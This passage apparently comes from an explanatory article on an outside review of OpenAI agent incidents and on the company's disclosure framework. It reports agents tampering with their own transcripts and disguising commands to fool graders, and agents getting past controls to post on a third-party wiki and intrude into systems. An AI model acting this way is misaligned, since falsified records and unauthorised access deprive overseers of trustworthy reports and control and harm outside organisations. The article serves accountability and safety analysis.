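The investigators also looked at whether agents could falsify the record, and at least 20% of the agents in their data showed clear interest in tampering with their own transcripts. In about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, an agent had disguised which command it ran, always on a small scale. OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. Both statements can be true if the monitors used a different record from the one the investigators received, but neither report establishes whether they did. The agents were trying to fool the scoring software, and the investigators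 saw no case of an agent trying to deceive people, but the same technique could still make an investigation harder.

### What the investigators weren't asked

OpenAI set the scope of the review. Fortune (2026) reports that the review covered 7 to 13 July. METR says the formal period began on 26 June, but virtually all the transcripts it read dated from 7 July or later. The review excluded the earlier incidents in training, the later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, and the company's investigation and planned fixes.

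The outsiders therefore examined how the agents behaved and hardly touched on how OpenAI responded. The public has only OpenAI's account of the decisions on 27 June and 7 July. It is fairly candid and includes details that embarrass the company, but it omits the reasons the on-call staff gave, whether anyone objected to the restart, and who approved it. An outsider would need those facts to judge whether a better plan would have helped. NASA's accident boards, by comparison, questioned managers about their decisions as well as engineers about the hardware.

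OpenAI could also redact any information that wasn't already public, and it allowed the report to quote only thirty passages of the agents' raw reasoning. The investigators state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from what they note in the report. The three investigators had far too much material to read themselves, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. They took no payment but accepted roughly \$400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for their experiments.

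METR also admits that its staff knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in next time, and that this affected some of their drafting and editing choices. They stand by their conclusions. They deserve credit for disclosing this, and any investigator who depends on an invitation will feel the same pressure. OpenAI did invite them back twice after the first visit, and gave them a fuller set of transcripts when they pointed out gaps.

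### The wiki and the reporting framework

OpenAI was much less open about another incident. On 4 September, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported that AI agents had made about 17,000 posts on a German wiki for software developers, which had received around 20 edits in the previous ten years. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) describes how the researchers reconstructed deleted pages from the site's history. The next day, OpenAI acknowledged that the agents were its own and that it hadn't disclosed the incident. Its leaders had known for weeks, according to a Reuters report cited in The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*.

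A wiki full of agents' messages doesn't clearly fall under the EU code of practice's categories of security breaches and serious harm. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, told Fortune that the US transparency laws passed so far wouldn't cover such events, and that "voluntary disclosure has its limits". A company with a narrow list of reportable events can follow its rules and still leave outsiders to discover what its agents have been doing.

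OpenAI published its reporting framework on 16 September. Fried and Sabin report that any employee can flag a case for the safety and alignment teams to review. Someone who thinks OpenAI should disclose a case but is overruled can take it to senior leaders. This gives a team like the one that saw the message board in May a way to report what it saw. However, the framework concerns what OpenAI tells the public, so a case can move through it on time while the agents involved are still running.

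The framework might not have made OpenAI disclose the wiki episode much sooner. It generally puts complex cases involving third parties on a slower track, and both the wiki and Hugging Face belonged to third parties. OpenAI says it may publish a first notice before an investigation is complete. A stronger rule would require that notice whenever agents affect someone else's systems. The Hugging Face case suggests that OpenAI could manage this, since it went public within a day in that case.

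The first six cases reported under the framework suggest that detection is still slow. The earliest happened in October 2025, according to Fried and Sabin, but OpenAI says it observed all six in the previous six months. If both are right, OpenAI took at least four months to notice the earliest one. These cases predate the framework, so they are a baseline for judging it. The reporting deadlines don't limit the time between an event and its discovery, so that gap will be worth tracking.

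Kai Chen, who leads research on OpenAI's alignment team, told Fried and Sabin that the incidents happened because models had advanced faster than the company expected and its security controls weren't good enough to catch the behaviour. Many security experts put more weight on the weak controls, and think basic ones could have prevented many of the incidents. If they are right, OpenAI's failure to predict what its agents would do mattered less than it seems, because ordinary precautions could have stopped many of the incidents even if nobody had guessed the agents' plans.

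### Similar cases at Anthropic and Meta

Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed cases in which models reached real organisations during evaluations, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold*. Anthropic's four cases resulted from a configuration mistake. The OpenAI case is much stronger evidence of misalignment because its agents had to get past controls, and some of them recognised that they were doing something unauthorised.

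Anthropic's response was in one respect worse than OpenAI's. Anthropic took more than six months to discover its January incident, while OpenAI's next alert came about eight days after the break-in began. Neither company learned of the intrusion while it was happening. The same trigger would have applied at both companies, which is any contact between a test agent and a system outside the test. Staff could have written this trigger without knowing whether a faulty setting or an agent trying to get out would cause the contact.
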